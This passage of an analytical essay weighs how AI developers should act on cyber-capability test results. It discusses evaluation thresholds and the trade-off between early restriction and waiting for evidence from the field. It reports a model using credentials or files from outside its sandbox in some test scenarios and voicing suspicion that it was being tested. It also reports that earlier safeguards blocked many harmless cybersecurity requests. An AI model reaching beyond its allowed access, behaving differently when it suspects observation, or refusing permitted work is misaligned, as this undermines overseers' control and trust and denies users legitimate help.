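A model's behaviour during hacking tests can also affect decisions. Anthropic has raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in such tests. It discussed the change in its August 2026 Risk Report. For Mythos 5.2, the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. But suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in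 that of other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour elsewhere harder to predict.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends combining several kinds of evidence, because a single test is unlikely to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. It suggests testing models on the steps that hold attackers back most, such as finding a zero-day or gaining higher privileges. It says nobody yet knows which combination of results is enough.

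Most Forum members base their thresholds on whether a model greatly helps people with little expertise or can complete an attack without people. Meta's wording is among the most concrete. One of its thresholds is the automated takeover of a company-sized network with best-practice protection, such as full patching and multi-factor login. Zero Energy comes close to testing this, but its machines lacked recent updates. The members have not agreed on how to define "significant" help or state-of-the-art security, so two developers could draw different conclusions from the same result.

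### Acting on tests or waiting for the field

The main argument for acting early on test results is that evidence from real attacks arrives only after somebody has been harmed. That evidence is also slow to arrive. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted as far back as the previous December. Defenders need the time they would gain from early action, because open-weight models are only months behind and the NCSC warns that the newest models may already be able to take over some ordinary networks.

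RAND's trial gives developers a reason not to wait for a significant result from novices. It began in September 2025, the month Anthropic detected the Chinese campaign. The trial found no clear benefit to less skilled people from models of that period, but a well-organised group was already using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. A developer that had waited would have missed this more serious threat.

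The argument for waiting is that tests can exaggerate the danger and restrictions have drawbacks. Most tests leave out live defenders and switch the safeguards off. In June 2026, Epoch AI described sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities, partly because GPT-5.5 did equally well on a range of tests. Those tests were nearly saturated, so the sceptics' evidence was weak, but they were right that a developer's warnings need checking.

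Restrictions also hinder defenders. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks stopped harmless work.

I think the case for acting early is stronger when the developer keeps the model on its own servers, because it can loosen the restrictions within weeks, as Anthropic did with Fable. Developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, and tightening safeguards after a breach doesn't undo it. Field evidence is more useful for deciding how long to keep restrictions and whom they should cover. For example, if a larger trial with 2026 models again found little benefit to novices, a developer could relax the rules for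 ordinary accounts and concentrate on catching organised groups.
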